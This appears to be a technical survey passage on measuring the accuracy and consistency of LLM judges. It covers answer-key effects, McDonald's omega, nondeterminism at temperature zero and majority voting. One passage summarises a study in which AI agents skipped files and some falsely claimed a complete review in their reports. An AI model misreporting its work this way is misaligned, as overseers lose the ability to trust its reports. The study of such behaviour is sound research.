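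Errors in the answer key could also contribute to the gap. Suppose 1% of the keys are wrong, and a strong model gives the true answer to all of those questions but makes real mistakes on another 4%. A fifth of its "wrong" solutions are then right, and a perfect judge would reject only 80% of them. The same key errors have little effect for a model that fails on half the questions. They could explain some of the gap, but hardly a fall from 68% to 17%.

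Judges accepted right solutions more often on easier questions, but how often they rejected wrong ones showed no clear trend with difficulty. A tester who wants to know whether a judge catches mistakes therefore has more to gain from a stronger writer than from harder questions.

### Grading one solution at a time

In pointwise judgment, the judge only has to label each response "correct" or "incorrect", so every response has a right verdict. The tester doesn't need mixed pairs, but the share of correct responses affects the judge's score.

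In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) used this design to test 16 small judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They took 32,412 questions from eight benchmarks: three of mathematics, two of school science, and three of general reasoning and knowledge. Two "student" models, Qwen2.5-32B and the weaker Llama-3.1-8B, each wrote one solution to every question, for a total of 64,824. Laddha and colleagues chose students of different strength so that the judges would see many right and many wrong solutions.

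The judge received the question, the student's solution and the reference answer, plus worked reasoning where the benchmark had it. It was instructed to compare final answers and ignore the reasoning. This is much easier than judging a JudgeBench pair, where the judge has no reference answer, so scores on the two tests are not comparable.

The best judge, Phi-4 (14 billion parameters), agreed with the automatic checker on 89.55% of solutions, and Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion) agreed on 88.22%. Both did best when limited to a one-word verdict. Of the 13 judges that Laddha and colleagues tested both ways, eight did better on mathematics with a one-word verdict, and eight did better on general questions when they reasoned first. On WinoGrande, where the task is to work out what an ambiguous word refers to, reasoning first raised Qwen3-4B's score from 71.4% to 94.6%. The best three-judge vote scored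 only 0.06 points above Phi-4 alone, and debates between judges lowered accuracy.

Some of the judges' apparent errors probably arose because the program that checked the students' answers misread them. When they reasoned first, eight judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters all scored between 87.3% and 88.0% on ARC-Easy, one of the science benchmarks. Scores showed a similar plateau near 80% on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the best continuation of a text. Laddha and colleagues attribute the HellaSwag plateau to the need for common sense, but a judge needs little common sense to compare a student's choice with a reference answer. Misread answers are a more likely explanation. According to one of the paper's two descriptions of the program, it takes the first letter from A to D in a multiple-choice response, so it would misread any response that began by discussing an option the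 student later rejected.

### How the share of correct solutions changes the test

About 78% of the stronger student's solutions and 58% of the weaker student's were correct, or 68% overall, when each benchmark is weighted by its size. A judge that called every solution correct would therefore score about 68%. The smallest Qwen model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 67.9% when it gave one-word verdicts, so its accuracy is no evidence that it can judge solutions.

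If a share q of the solutions is correct, and a judge accepts correct solutions at rate t and rejects incorrect ones at rate r, its accuracy is

accuracy = qt + (1 − q)r.

The table applies this to three invented judges. The 58% and 78% columns correspond to the two students, and 95% is roughly the stronger student's accuracy on GSM8K.

| Judge | t | r | q = 50% | q = 58% | q = 78% | q = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
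| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 50.0% | 58.0% | 78.0% | 95.0% |
| Lenient | 95% | 60% | 77.5% | 80.3% | 87.3% | 93.3% |
| Strict | 80% | 90% | 85.0% | 84.2% | 82.2% | 80.5% |

The strict judge scores higher when half the solutions are correct, and the judge that accepts everything scores higher when 95% are. Laddha and colleagues found that judges tend to score higher on the stronger student's solutions, with a gap of 5 to 8 points for the weakest judge. The lenient judge in the table has a 7-point gap between the two students even though it judges both equally well.

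Zhou and colleagues avoid the problem by reporting t and r separately, along with their average, which does not depend on q. We can estimate both rates for Phi-4 because Laddha and colleagues say that 60 to 65% of the top judges' errors with one-word verdicts were wrong answers that the judge accepted. If that share holds for Phi-4, it accepted about 94% of the solutions labelled correct and rejected about 79% of those labelled incorrect. Its accuracy of 89.55% therefore hides a weakness at catching mistakes, unless the program misread many correct solutions and labelled them incorrect.

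Pointwise verdicts also depend on how strict the judge is. When Laddha and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B to grade like a supportive teacher and give partial credit, its accuracy fell from 86.8% to 76.6% because it accepted more wrong solutions. Pairs remove this problem because exactly one response is right, so a judge can't improve its score by being lenient toward both.

### Hard pairs and the ordinary mix

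JudgeBench separates judges well. With the same prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 31 points higher on it than Claude 3 Haiku. But on the solutions that Laddha and colleagues used, the best seven of the 16 judges scored within 1.8 points of each other.

But a judge that scores low on hard pairs can still lose little in ordinary use. Suppose that a model is right 90% of the time on every question, and a judge picks the better of two attempts. Both attempts are right in 81% of cases, both are wrong in 1%, and they differ in 18%. A judge that picks correctly in 65% of the mixed pairs ends up with a right answer 92.7% of the time. Picking at random would give 90%, and a perfect judge would reach 99%. Improving the judge by ten points on mixed pairs raises the final accuracy by only 1.8 points.

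How well JudgeBench represents a judge's work depends on what the judge is used for. A judge that picks the best of several attempts by one model compares pairs much like JudgeBench's, but also many in which both attempts are right or both are wrong. When a judge compares two chat assistants, the responses come from different models and can differ in length, tone and layout. JudgeBench largely removes those differences to measure reasoning, so it can't show how often a judge would prefer a polished wrong response from one assistant to a plain right one from another.

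## Measuring agreement across repeated runs with McDonald's omega

When a judge gives different verdicts on the same input, the tester needs to measure how well the judge's repeated runs agree. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty proposed using McDonald's omega for this, a coefficient that psychologists use to assess questionnaires, and applied it in December 2024 to judges of BBH responses. They wanted a measure of reliability that works without an answer key, so that testers could also use it on open-ended questions.

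### One hundred verdicts on each question

Schroeder and Wood-Doughty drew one question at random from each category of BBH, SQuAD and MT-Bench, 55 in total. MT-Bench has eight categories and BBH has 23 or 27 tasks, depending on how they are counted, which leaves 24 or 20 questions from SQuAD. Five small open models (LLaMA-3-8B, Vicuna-7B, Gemma-7B, Phi-2 and Falcon-7B) answered every question with step-by-step reasoning.

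The judges were Starling-LM-7B-beta, Gemma-1.1-7b-it and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, all with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The researchers chose judges from outside the five writers so that no model would judge its own response. But two of the judges are closely related to writers, so they may still favor familiar phrasing.

Each judge received the question and the five responses, labelled A to E, and had to pick the strongest based on accuracy, utility and relevance. The order of the responses was randomized for each question but stayed the same in every replication. Each judge evaluated each question 100 times at each of five temperatures (1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0), for a total of 27,500 verdicts per judge.

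The prompt asked for the letter first and an explanation afterwards. An explanation that follows the letter can't influence it, although Schroeder and Wood-Doughty describe this method as chain-of-thought judging. If the judges kept to the format, each verdict was close to a single random draw among five letters.

### How omega works

Suppose a table has a row for each question and a column for each replication, with a numerical score in every cell. The factor model behind omega describes the score of question q in replication i as

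x = μᵢ + λᵢt + e.

Here μᵢ is the average score in replication i, and t is the common factor, which represents what the scores for question q have in common across replications. The loading λᵢ is how strongly replication i reflects the common factor, and e is random error. The common factor has a variance of 1 across questions.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter, derives omega by adding up each row. The common factor is the same in every column, so its contributions reinforce each other, while independent errors partly cancel. Omega is the share of the variance in these sums that comes from the common factor:

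ω = (Σλᵢ)² / [(Σλᵢ)² + Σθᵢᵢ + 2Σθᵢⱼ].

The first two sums run over all n replications, and the last runs over all pairs with i < j. θᵢᵢ is the error variance of replication i. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty define θᵢⱼ as the covariance between replications i and j, but it has to be the covariance between their errors, because the loadings already account for what the replications share.

For example, if three replications are standardized to a total variance of 1 and each has a loading of 0.8, each error variance is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. If the errors are independent, omega is 2.4² / (2.4² + 3 × 0.36) = 5.76 / 6.84, or 0.84.

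The method rests on three assumptions:

1. Random error adds to the true score.
2. The errors of different replications are uncorrelated.
3. All replications measure a single trait.

Schroeder and Wood-Doughty call the second and third trivial here, because the runs are independent and all use the same prompt. This is reasonable for numerical scores. A tester can define a question's true score as the judge's average over infinitely many runs, and each run's difference from that average is then error with a mean of zero. A true score in this sense is only the score the judge tends to give, whether or not that score is correct.

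Psychologists often prefer omega to the older Cronbach's alpha because alpha assumes that all loadings are equal, while some questionnaire items reflect the common factor more strongly than others. Repeated runs of one prompt are interchangeable, so there is no reason to expect one run to reflect the common factor more strongly than another. With equal loadings and independent errors, alpha and omega give the same value.

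### The results

| Judge | Benchmark | T = 1 | T = 0.75 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starling | BBH | 0.702 | 0.713 | 0.703 | 0.677 |
| Starling | SQuAD | 0.632 | 0.639 | 0.644 | 0.598 |
| Starling | MT-Bench | 0.462 | 0.618 | 0.476 | 0.640 |
| Llama | BBH | 0.712 | 0.698 | 0.680 | 0.661 |
| Llama | SQuAD | 0.632 | 0.655 | 0.554 | 0.533 |
| Llama | MT-Bench | 0.590 | 0.556 | 0.602 | 0.421 |
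| Gemma | BBH | 0.723 | 0.770 | 0.788 | 0.803 |
| Gemma | SQuAD | 0.640 | 0.730 | 0.751 | 0.770 |
| Gemma | MT-Bench | 0.605 | 0.585 | 0.732 | 0.637 |

At temperature 0, omega was 1 for every judge and benchmark because 100 identical verdicts contain no error variance. A judge that picked the worst response every time would also get 1.

At the other temperatures, omega was higher on BBH than on SQuAD in all 12 comparisons, and lowest on MT-Bench in 10 of them. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty interpret the values with a rule of thumb for questionnaires, in which values above 0.9 are excellent, 0.7 to 0.8 are acceptable and below 0.5 are unacceptable. They call Starling and Llama "questionable, at best", although four of the eight BBH values for those two judges are acceptable by this rule.

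Other studies have measured inter-rater reliability instead. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty consider this measure unsuitable for an LLM judge because it assumes several human raters rather than one model that may be biased.

### Reliability of a hundred runs and of one

Omega describes the sum of all the replications, but most people run a judge once. If the replications are equivalent and the correlation between any two of them is r, each loading is √r and each error variance is 1 − r. The formula then becomes

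ω = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r).

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which gives the reliability of a longer test from that of a shorter one. Omega grows with the number of runs even though the judge stays the same:

| Correlation between two runs (r) | ω for 3 runs | ω for 10 runs | ω for 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
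| 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Under a fixed rule of thumb, a judge with r = 0.10 is unacceptable after three runs and excellent after a hundred, so the same rule cannot work for every number of replications.

Two later studies report figures that let a reader check the formula. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) used GPT-4.1-mini to grade, on a scale from 1 to 4, how far simulated sellers were coordinating their prices. The judge graded 500 trading rounds ten times each, and omega was 0.996. The formula converts this to a single-run correlation of 0.96, close to the study's Krippendorff's alpha of 0.948, which measures agreement between individual runs.

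*Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) had three models score 996 student responses three times each. For the GPT model, the reliability was 0.935 for a single run and 0.977 for the average of three runs, as the formula predicts. But exact agreement between its runs averaged only 36%. The differences averaged 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 4, which was small compared with the spread of the scores, so the runs ranked the responses in nearly the same order. A tester who needs the same score every time would also want to measure exact agreement.

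For the BBH results, the formula gives surprisingly low values of r. With 100 runs, an omega of 0.70 implies r = 0.7 / (100 − 99 × 0.7), or about 0.02. Across the whole table, r would lie between 0.007 and 0.039. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty don't make this conversion, which assumes that they computed omega for the sum of 100 equivalent replications. If they computed it that way, knowing a judge's verdict in one run would barely help the tester predict its verdict in the next.

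The effect of temperature makes this hard to believe. Suppose that a judge has one favourite among the five responses to each question and likes the other four equally, and that its favourites are spread evenly over the letters. Then r is the square of the difference between the favourite's probability and any other response's probability. An omega of 0.70 at temperature 1 requires a probability of about 32% for the favourite and 17% for each of the others. At temperature 0.25, the temperature formula implies that the same judge would pick its favourite 76% of the time, which would raise omega to 0.99. The reported BBH values changed little, from 0.70 to 0.68 for Starling, from 0.71 to 0.66 for Llama, and from 0.72 to 0.80 for Gemma.

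The type of omega may be part of the explanation. The researchers used a Python package, *reliabiliPy*, whose PyPI page lists several versions of the coefficient. The paper doesn't specify which version it reports or how it arranged the verdicts in the table. The package mostly follows an R function described in R Documentation's *Calculate McDonald's omega estimates of general and total factor saturation*. The function finds several factors, rotates them, and separates a general factor, which all columns share, from group factors, which only some columns share. Omega total counts both as reliable variance, but omega hierarchical counts only the general factor. Replications of one prompt have no real groups, but chance patterns in a small table can look like groups and lower omega hierarchical. In that case, a value of 0.70 could come from a judge whose runs agree quite well.

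If the table's rows were questions, it was small, with 100 columns but at most 27 rows for any benchmark. Even Cronbach's alpha, which needs no search for factors, is unstable with so few rows. By a standard approximation for normally distributed scores, if the true alpha is 0.70, 95% of studies with 27 questions would find a value between 0.44 and 0.81. With the eight questions from MT-Bench and a true alpha of 0.60, the range would run from below zero to 0.82. Temperature therefore need not be the cause of the jumps in the MT-Bench results, such as Starling's from 0.476 to 0.640.

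### Letters are not quantities

The factor model requires numbers, and the package accepts either a numerical dataset or a table of correlations, but the judges produced letters. If A is coded as 1 and E as 5, a judge that alternates between A and E appears much less consistent than one that alternates between A and B, even though the researchers had assigned the letters at random.

Suppose a test has two questions, with responses A to E scored 1 to 5, and the judge picks each of two responses half the time on each question. If it picks A and B on the first question and D and E on the second, the average scores are 1.5 and 4.5, the questions account for 90% of the variance, and r is 0.9. If the responses are then reshuffled so that the same picks are labelled A and E on the first question and B and D on the second, both averages are 3 and r is zero. The judge still picks the same responses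 equally often, and two runs on the same question still agree half the time.

When a judge failed to name a best response, Schroeder and Wood-Doughty recorded the failure as one extra category. They conclude that their results are an upper bound on reliability, especially for judges that often failed, because two failed runs count as agreeing. This reasoning is right for a measure that only checks whether two verdicts match, but in a numerical model the effect also depends on the number assigned to a failure.

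One way to avoid arbitrary numbers is to give every response its own row, with a 1 in each replication in which the judge picked it and a 0 in the others. If two runs pick the same one of five responses with probability P, the correlation between runs is then

r = (P − 0.2) / 0.8.

In the example, r is 0.375 before and after the reshuffle. The formula subtracts the agreement a judge would reach by picking letters at random, so r measures agreement corrected for chance. Stanford AIMS Lab recommends such a measure, usually Cohen's kappa, for categorical verdicts and reserves omega for graded or continuous scores. The collusion study's scores are suitable for omega because a grade of 4 means more coordination than a grade of 1.

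### Consistent for the wrong reason

A bias that affects every replication in the same way raises omega. The researchers shuffled the responses to each question but kept that order across runs. If a judge always picks the longest response, the letter it picks varies across questions but not across runs, so omega is 1. In that case, the common factor is length. The prompt tells the judge to ignore length, but omega can't show whether it did.

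An answer key could reveal the bias, but this test's key seldom identified a best response because the five responses to a question were often all wrong on BBH and usually all correct on SQuAD.

Schroeder and Wood-Doughty argue that omega was higher on BBH because low accuracy makes the best response stand out, whereas judges struggle to choose between several good ones. That could be true when only one of the five responses is right, but it doesn't obviously apply when all five are wrong, which was more common. Comparing omega between BBH questions with one correct response and those with none would test this explanation.

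Inconsistency may also be harmless on SQuAD. If five responses all give the right answer in similar words, a judge that picks one at random makes no mistake, but the changes in its picks across runs still lower omega.

### The same judge on a different set of responses

Omega also depends on how much the responses differ. A judge might call right responses "correct" in 95% of runs and wrong responses "correct" in 5%. If half of the responses are right, r is 0.81 and omega for 100 runs is 0.998. If all of them are right, the true scores don't vary, so omega is zero apart from chance variation. Two runs agree 90.5% of the time in both cases.

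In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) measured a similar effect with a related coefficient, KR-20, which is the version of Cronbach's alpha for yes-or-no items. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short answers to science questions against checklists of ten claims, which took the place of replications. Zhu chose which claims each answer would include, so the right verdict on every claim was known.

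KR-20 was 0.5223 on the 180 answers for which the judge returned usable verdicts, and 0.5231 for the error-free verdicts. Treating 0.52 as the judge's reliability would therefore give a perfect judge the same mediocre rating. The values are so close partly by coincidence, as Zhu acknowledges. The judge made errors on 4.72% of the claims, and independent errors at that rate would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47. But the errors tended to cluster in the same answers, which raised it again.

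Zhu then simulated a judge with the same error rate and changed only the answers. The average KR-20 was 0.01 when every answer had the same chance of containing each claim, and 0.68 when that chance varied from 10% to 90% between answers. A judge with a 10% error rate could get the same KR-20 as one with a 20% error rate if the second judged a more varied set of answers.

These results concern agreement between checklist items, not between repeated runs, so they don't show that the omegas for BBH are wrong. But every coefficient that divides true variance by total variance depends on how much the judged material varies. The difference between BBH and SQuAD could therefore come from the judges, the questions, or how the best responses happened to be distributed among the letters.

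Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, also argue that omega uses only the observed scores and cannot separate the judge's own stability from differences between the samples. They instead estimate a hidden quality for every sample while varying the prompt slightly with typing errors, line breaks and synonyms. They also compute a reliability coefficient and treat a value below 0.7 as a sign that a model lacks the basic ability to judge. Zhu objects that this coefficient, too, depends on the spread of the samples.

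Zhu also objects to repeated runs because running a judge again on the same prompt measures "decode-time sampling noise", which Zhu considers a property of the sampling procedure and not of the judge. In a small pilot with 20 answers, the judge gave identical scores both times, so the coefficient was 1.000, as it would have been for a bad judge. Zhu would instead vary the wording of the instructions, since a judge whose scores are stable under one wording may still change them under another. This requires more than a few wordings. In simulations with three, the coefficient for one judge averaged 0.865, but its 5th and 95th percentiles were 0.67 and 0.99.

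The objection goes a little too far. Temperature sets the amount of randomness, but the gap between the probabilities of A and B depends on the judge and the question. A judge that gives A and B probabilities of 55% and 45% at temperature 1 will change its verdict far more often than one that gives them 95% and 5%. Zhu is right that variation across repeated runs is only one kind of instability, and that a perfect score for agreement across those runs is not evidence of a good judge.

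### Do better models make less reliable judges?

Gemma had the highest omegas in the BBH study, followed by Starling and then Llama. On Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes on their responses, the order was reversed, with Llama 65th, Starling 78th and Gemma 98th. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty suggest that developers may be gaining performance at the expense of reliable judgment.

Three models are too few to support this. If reliability were unrelated to performance, the two rankings would still be exact opposites one time in six. Second and third place in reliability are also nearly tied. Averaged over the four temperatures above zero, Starling's omega on BBH was 0.70 and Llama's was 0.69. At temperature 1, Llama was ahead on BBH and MT-Bench and level on SQuAD, so the rankings were no longer exact opposites. The results support only the narrower claim that Gemma had higher omegas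 than the other two models.

Even that advantage may have causes other than steadier judgment. A judge that often failed to name a response would benefit from the rule that counts all failures as one category, and a judge whose choices happened to be spread more widely over the letters would have more variance between questions.

### High reliability on Head-to-Tail

Schroeder and Wood-Doughty also tested the judges on a simpler task, using Head-to-Tail, a benchmark of factual questions grouped by how popular their subjects are. Vicuna-7B answered academic questions from the "head" group, and the same three judges labeled each response correct or incorrect. This time the judges' prompt included the reference answer.

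The original benchmark study found that 3.9% of Vicuna's responses were correct. In a single run, the three judges marked 3.87%, 3.97% and 4.07% correct. Omega was 0.990 for Starling and Llama and 0.989 for Gemma, far higher than in the main experiment. The researchers expected this because each judge had only two options and could see the right answer.

The share of responses judged correct still varied by up to 1% in either direction from run to run. If this means percentage points, the variation is a quarter of the score, enough to change the order of two weak models. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty conclude that important errors can remain even when omega is very high.

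The formula for equivalent replications shows how this can happen, assuming again that omega refers to the sum of 100 runs. An omega of 0.99 corresponds to a single-run correlation of about 0.5. If 4% of the responses are judged correct, two runs would still agree on 96% of all responses, because most of them are plainly wrong. But a response judged correct in one run would have only about a 51% chance of getting the same verdict in the next. Omega is high because it describes the sum of 100 runs, whereas the original study's score came from a single run.

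### The case for the method

The best argument for measuring reliability this way is that it doesn't require an answer key. One of the paper's examples is a judge that evaluates how well another model moderates social media. People may disagree about the right decisions, so accuracy is hard to measure, but anyone can run the judge again. If its verdicts change substantially, a single verdict is a poor basis for a decision, and a person may need to look at the case.

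Schroeder and Wood-Doughty compare reliability to a confidence interval or standard error, which researchers routinely report next to a result. Setting the temperature to zero hides the judge's uncertainty but doesn't remove it. This part of their argument doesn't depend on omega, so the objections about letters, factors and small samples don't weaken it.

Omega is most useful when the judge gives numerical grades and the tester plans to average them. It then estimates how much of the variation in the averages would reappear in a new set of runs, and the formula gives the number of runs needed. If r is 0.5, an omega of 0.9 requires nine runs. When the judge chooses among responses instead, the tester can report the share of runs that disagree, which is easier to interpret and doesn't require turning letters into numbers.

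## Repeated runs of current judges and what majority votes repair

When a judge chooses between responses, counts of its verdicts are easier to interpret than omega. Suppose a judge picks response A with probability p each time it sees a pair, and picks B otherwise. If A is the more likely choice, a share 1 − p of the judge's runs go against the majority. Two runs differ with probability 2p(1 − p). All n runs agree with probability pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ.

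| p | Runs against the majority | Two runs differ | Ten runs all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 2% | 90% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 18% | 35% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 32% | 11% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 48% | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 0.2% |

Researchers use "flip rate" for two different measures. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) uses it for the chance that two runs differ, while Yagubyan uses it for the share of runs that disagree with the majority. At p = 0.9, the first is almost twice the second.

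The share of unanimous questions depends heavily on the number of runs. If a judge has a 0.9 probability of giving a particular verdict on each run, its verdicts will be unanimous 73% of the time with three runs and 0.5% of the time with fifty. The share of verdicts against the majority is also too low when there are few runs, because the same runs determine which verdict is the majority. A judge that tosses a fair coin eight times will have only 36% of its verdicts in the minority on average, rather than 50%. The chance that two runs differ doesn't have this problem.

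If a question has exactly one right verdict, disagreement between runs also sets a minimum error rate, even without the answer key. At least one of two differing verdicts must be wrong, so a judge whose runs differ 18% of the time is wrong in at least 9% of runs, and possibly far more.

### Why a hosted judge varies at temperature zero

Even at temperature zero, a judge can give different verdicts on the same prompt, because computers round after each addition and the order of the additions can change the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

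Thinking Machines attributes the differences between repeated runs to batch size. A provider's server processes requests from many users together, and its software splits up the additions in the model's calculations differently for small and large batches. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which the tester can neither see nor control. Thinking Machines rejects the common explanation that graphics processors do many calculations at once and add up the results in whatever order they finish, because multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times gave exactly the same result each time.

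To measure the effect, the researchers sent a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers switched to software that adds in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. The new software was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to produce 1,000 short outputs in a separate test. Testers who run an open model themselves can choose the slower software, but users of a commercial judge usually can't.

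These differences affect a judge more when it writes out its reasoning, since one changed word can affect everything after it. They matter most in close calls. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared token probabilities across processors and batch sizes and found that probabilities close to 0 or 1 hardly changed, but those between 0.2 and 0.8 changed significantly.

The same differences affect models that solve fixed-answer questions. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, had a standard deviation of 5 to 6 points across computing set-ups, compared with 0.6 to 1.6 points on the larger MATH500 set. Part of the gap arises because AIME has only 30 questions, so each one is worth more than three points.

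### How often current judges change their verdicts

Ayyagari fixed the judge's version and set its temperature to zero. In a pilot, Gemini 2.5 Pro compared responses from two smaller Gemini models to 50 prompts from Arena-Hard, a benchmark of requests that people had sent to chatbots. It judged each pair ten times. On average, two runs gave different verdicts on 6.4% of the prompts. The judge gave the same verdict all ten times on 40 of the prompts, while on the other ten prompts, two runs differed 32% of the time. The same model won overall in every run.

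The full study compared responses from ten models with those of a fixed baseline model. It covered all 500 Arena-Hard prompts and the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2, a similar benchmark, again with ten runs. The table shows how often two runs differed.

| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |
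| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed |

The judges differ mainly in how many comparisons they give different verdicts on across runs. Gemini changed its verdict at least once on 12.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons, and Haiku on about 0.4%. Among the comparisons where a judge's verdict changed, two runs differed 34 to 40% of the time for every judge.

Haiku may be less consistent than it looks. Ayyagari did not prevent caching, in which a provider returns a stored verdict instead of running the model again. Caching would lower all the rates, and if it was more common for Haiku, it would explain part of the gap.

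Adding up the verdicts averages out most of the noise. Gemini's rankings had the same top five models in all ten runs on both benchmarks. Sonnet 4.5 was less stable, and its top three on Arena-Hard differed in at least half of all pairs of runs.

A steady average can also hide many more changes than this. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) ran GPT-4.1 three times in one day at temperature zero on 500 coding and mathematics prompts from a newer version of Arena-Hard. The total score for the model under test stayed between 52.8 and 54.0 out of 100, but on average 21.2% of prompts changed outcome (win, tie or loss) between two runs. The changes nearly cancelled out. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved toward one model and 49 toward the other.

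Part of this high rate comes from the scoring. Each outcome is the average of two verdicts on a five-point scale, one for each order of the responses, so a small change in one verdict can turn a tie into a win. But counting the narrowest wins as ties only lowers the rate to 19.3%.

Whether the judge reasons before its verdict probably matters more. Yorke also repeated seven other versions of the judge's prompt. When the judge reasoned first, 18 to 21% of outcomes changed, compared with 2 to 7% when it gave only a label. This fits the numerical explanation, since a single label leaves little room for small differences to grow. But the label-only judge was steadier partly because it declared more ties. With the standard criteria, it called 43.5% of prompts a tie, while the judge that reasoned first did so for 18.5%.

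Yagubyan ran two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, at temperature 1. Each judge compared two responses to each of 29 tasks, 50 times per task. On average, 13.6% of runs differed from the task's most common verdict. The median task had a rate of 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but one task reached 56%, which was possible only because the judge could also call a tie. Ayyagari's measure would give a rate between about 14% and 25% for the same verdicts, depending on how the disagreement is spread over the tasks.

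Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality, which the judges rated 9.3 and 9.4 out of ten on average, so these rates are probably higher than for ordinary pairs. The order of the responses also varied at random between runs, which may explain some of the changes. At temperature zero, the shares against the majority fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

A judge with a narrower task also changed few of its verdicts. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked AI agents to review collections of files and recorded which files they opened. When an agent had skipped some, Claude Opus 4.8 received the agent's final report and a list of the skipped files, and judged whether the report admitted the gap, left it out, or falsely claimed a complete review.

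Smyth and colleagues had it judge all 774 such reports eight times each. All eight verdicts agreed on 705 reports (91.1%), and 97.7% of individual verdicts matched the majority. Of the 69 reports with mixed verdicts, 43 were split between a false claim and an omission. That distinction depends on wording, such as whether an agent that says it "cross-checked" 240 files has claimed to read them.

### Few repeated runs have a key

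None of these four studies scores repeated verdicts against an answer key. The prompts in Ayyagari's study are mostly open-ended. Yorke's mathematics prompts and some of Yagubyan's tasks may have definite answers, but the judges in both studies choose which response is better overall. The agents' reports fall into defined categories, but the repeated runs are compared only with the majority verdict. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty ran judges 100 times on BBH questions, but they reported omega rather than how often the verdicts were right.

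*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) comes closer. In that study, JEV, the commercial judge that returns probabilities without text, decided whether graded chemistry answers from the RiceChem dataset met specific criteria. Over five passes, 2.9% of the decisions changed at least once, and accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.36 points. JEV's average probability was between 0.4 and 0.6 for every decision that changed. Luna, a language-model judge in the same study, gave the same verdict twice on 71 of 82 items, but these items used graded scales, which leave more room for small changes than a choice between met and not met.

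### What a majority vote does

If a single run is right with probability c, and the runs are independent, a majority of n runs (with n odd) is right with probability

Σ C(n, k) cᵏ(1 − c)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. With 11 votes, a judge that is right 60% of the time per run rises to about 75%, and one that is right 40% of the time falls to about 25%. With 51 votes, they reach 93% and 7%. Voting converges on the judge's most frequent verdict, so it removes errors only where that verdict is right. Where it is wrong, voting removes the occasional right answers. Only the answer key shows which is happening.

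The number of runs needed for a stable majority verdict depends on how strongly the judge favours one verdict. If a judge favours a verdict 90% of the time, a majority vote over three runs will return it 97% of the time. If it favours the verdict only 55% of the time, the vote needs about 270 runs to return it 95% of the time.

Yagubyan estimated how many runs are needed by drawing small samples of runs and comparing their majority with the majority of all 50. One run matched it 86.6% of the time, three runs about 90%, and 11 runs 95%, so 11 runs are enough to find these judges' usual verdict on a typical task in this set. On the 15 tasks with the most disagreement, even 50 runs were not enough for 95%. Yagubyan suggests running 5 to 10 trials on every question and 20 to 50 on those where the vote turns out to be close, which saves money. The paper also describes verdicts that differ from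 the majority as "incorrect", but there is no way to tell whether they are without an answer key.

Majority voting can lower a judge's accuracy on a whole test. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 30% of the time on the other half, for an average of 60%. The majority of 11 votes is right almost every time on the first half but only 8% of the time on the second, so the average falls to 54%. A judge that is right 60% of the time on every question has the same accuracy in single runs, but voting would raise it to 75%.

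Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, measured the effect of voting on SummaC, a benchmark in which the judge decides whether a summary is consistent with an article. Each summary's single human label serves as the answer key. Three open models judged each summary three times. The table gives balanced accuracies, which average the accuracy on consistent summaries and the accuracy on inconsistent ones. The predictions in the table were calculated with the formula, assuming that every summary had the same chance of a correct verdict.

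| Judge | Single run | Vote of three | Predicted vote | Sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 61.4% | 63.5% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8% | 72.3% | 78.1% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 79.4% | 80.6% | 89.0% | 79.2% |

Voting helped all three judges, but much less than the formula predicts. Qwen, the most consistent of the three, gained 1.2 points instead of 9.6. Most of its errors must have occurred in at least two of the three runs, so a majority vote couldn't correct them. Some of these apparent errors may also be mistakes in the human labels, which more votes wouldn't fix.

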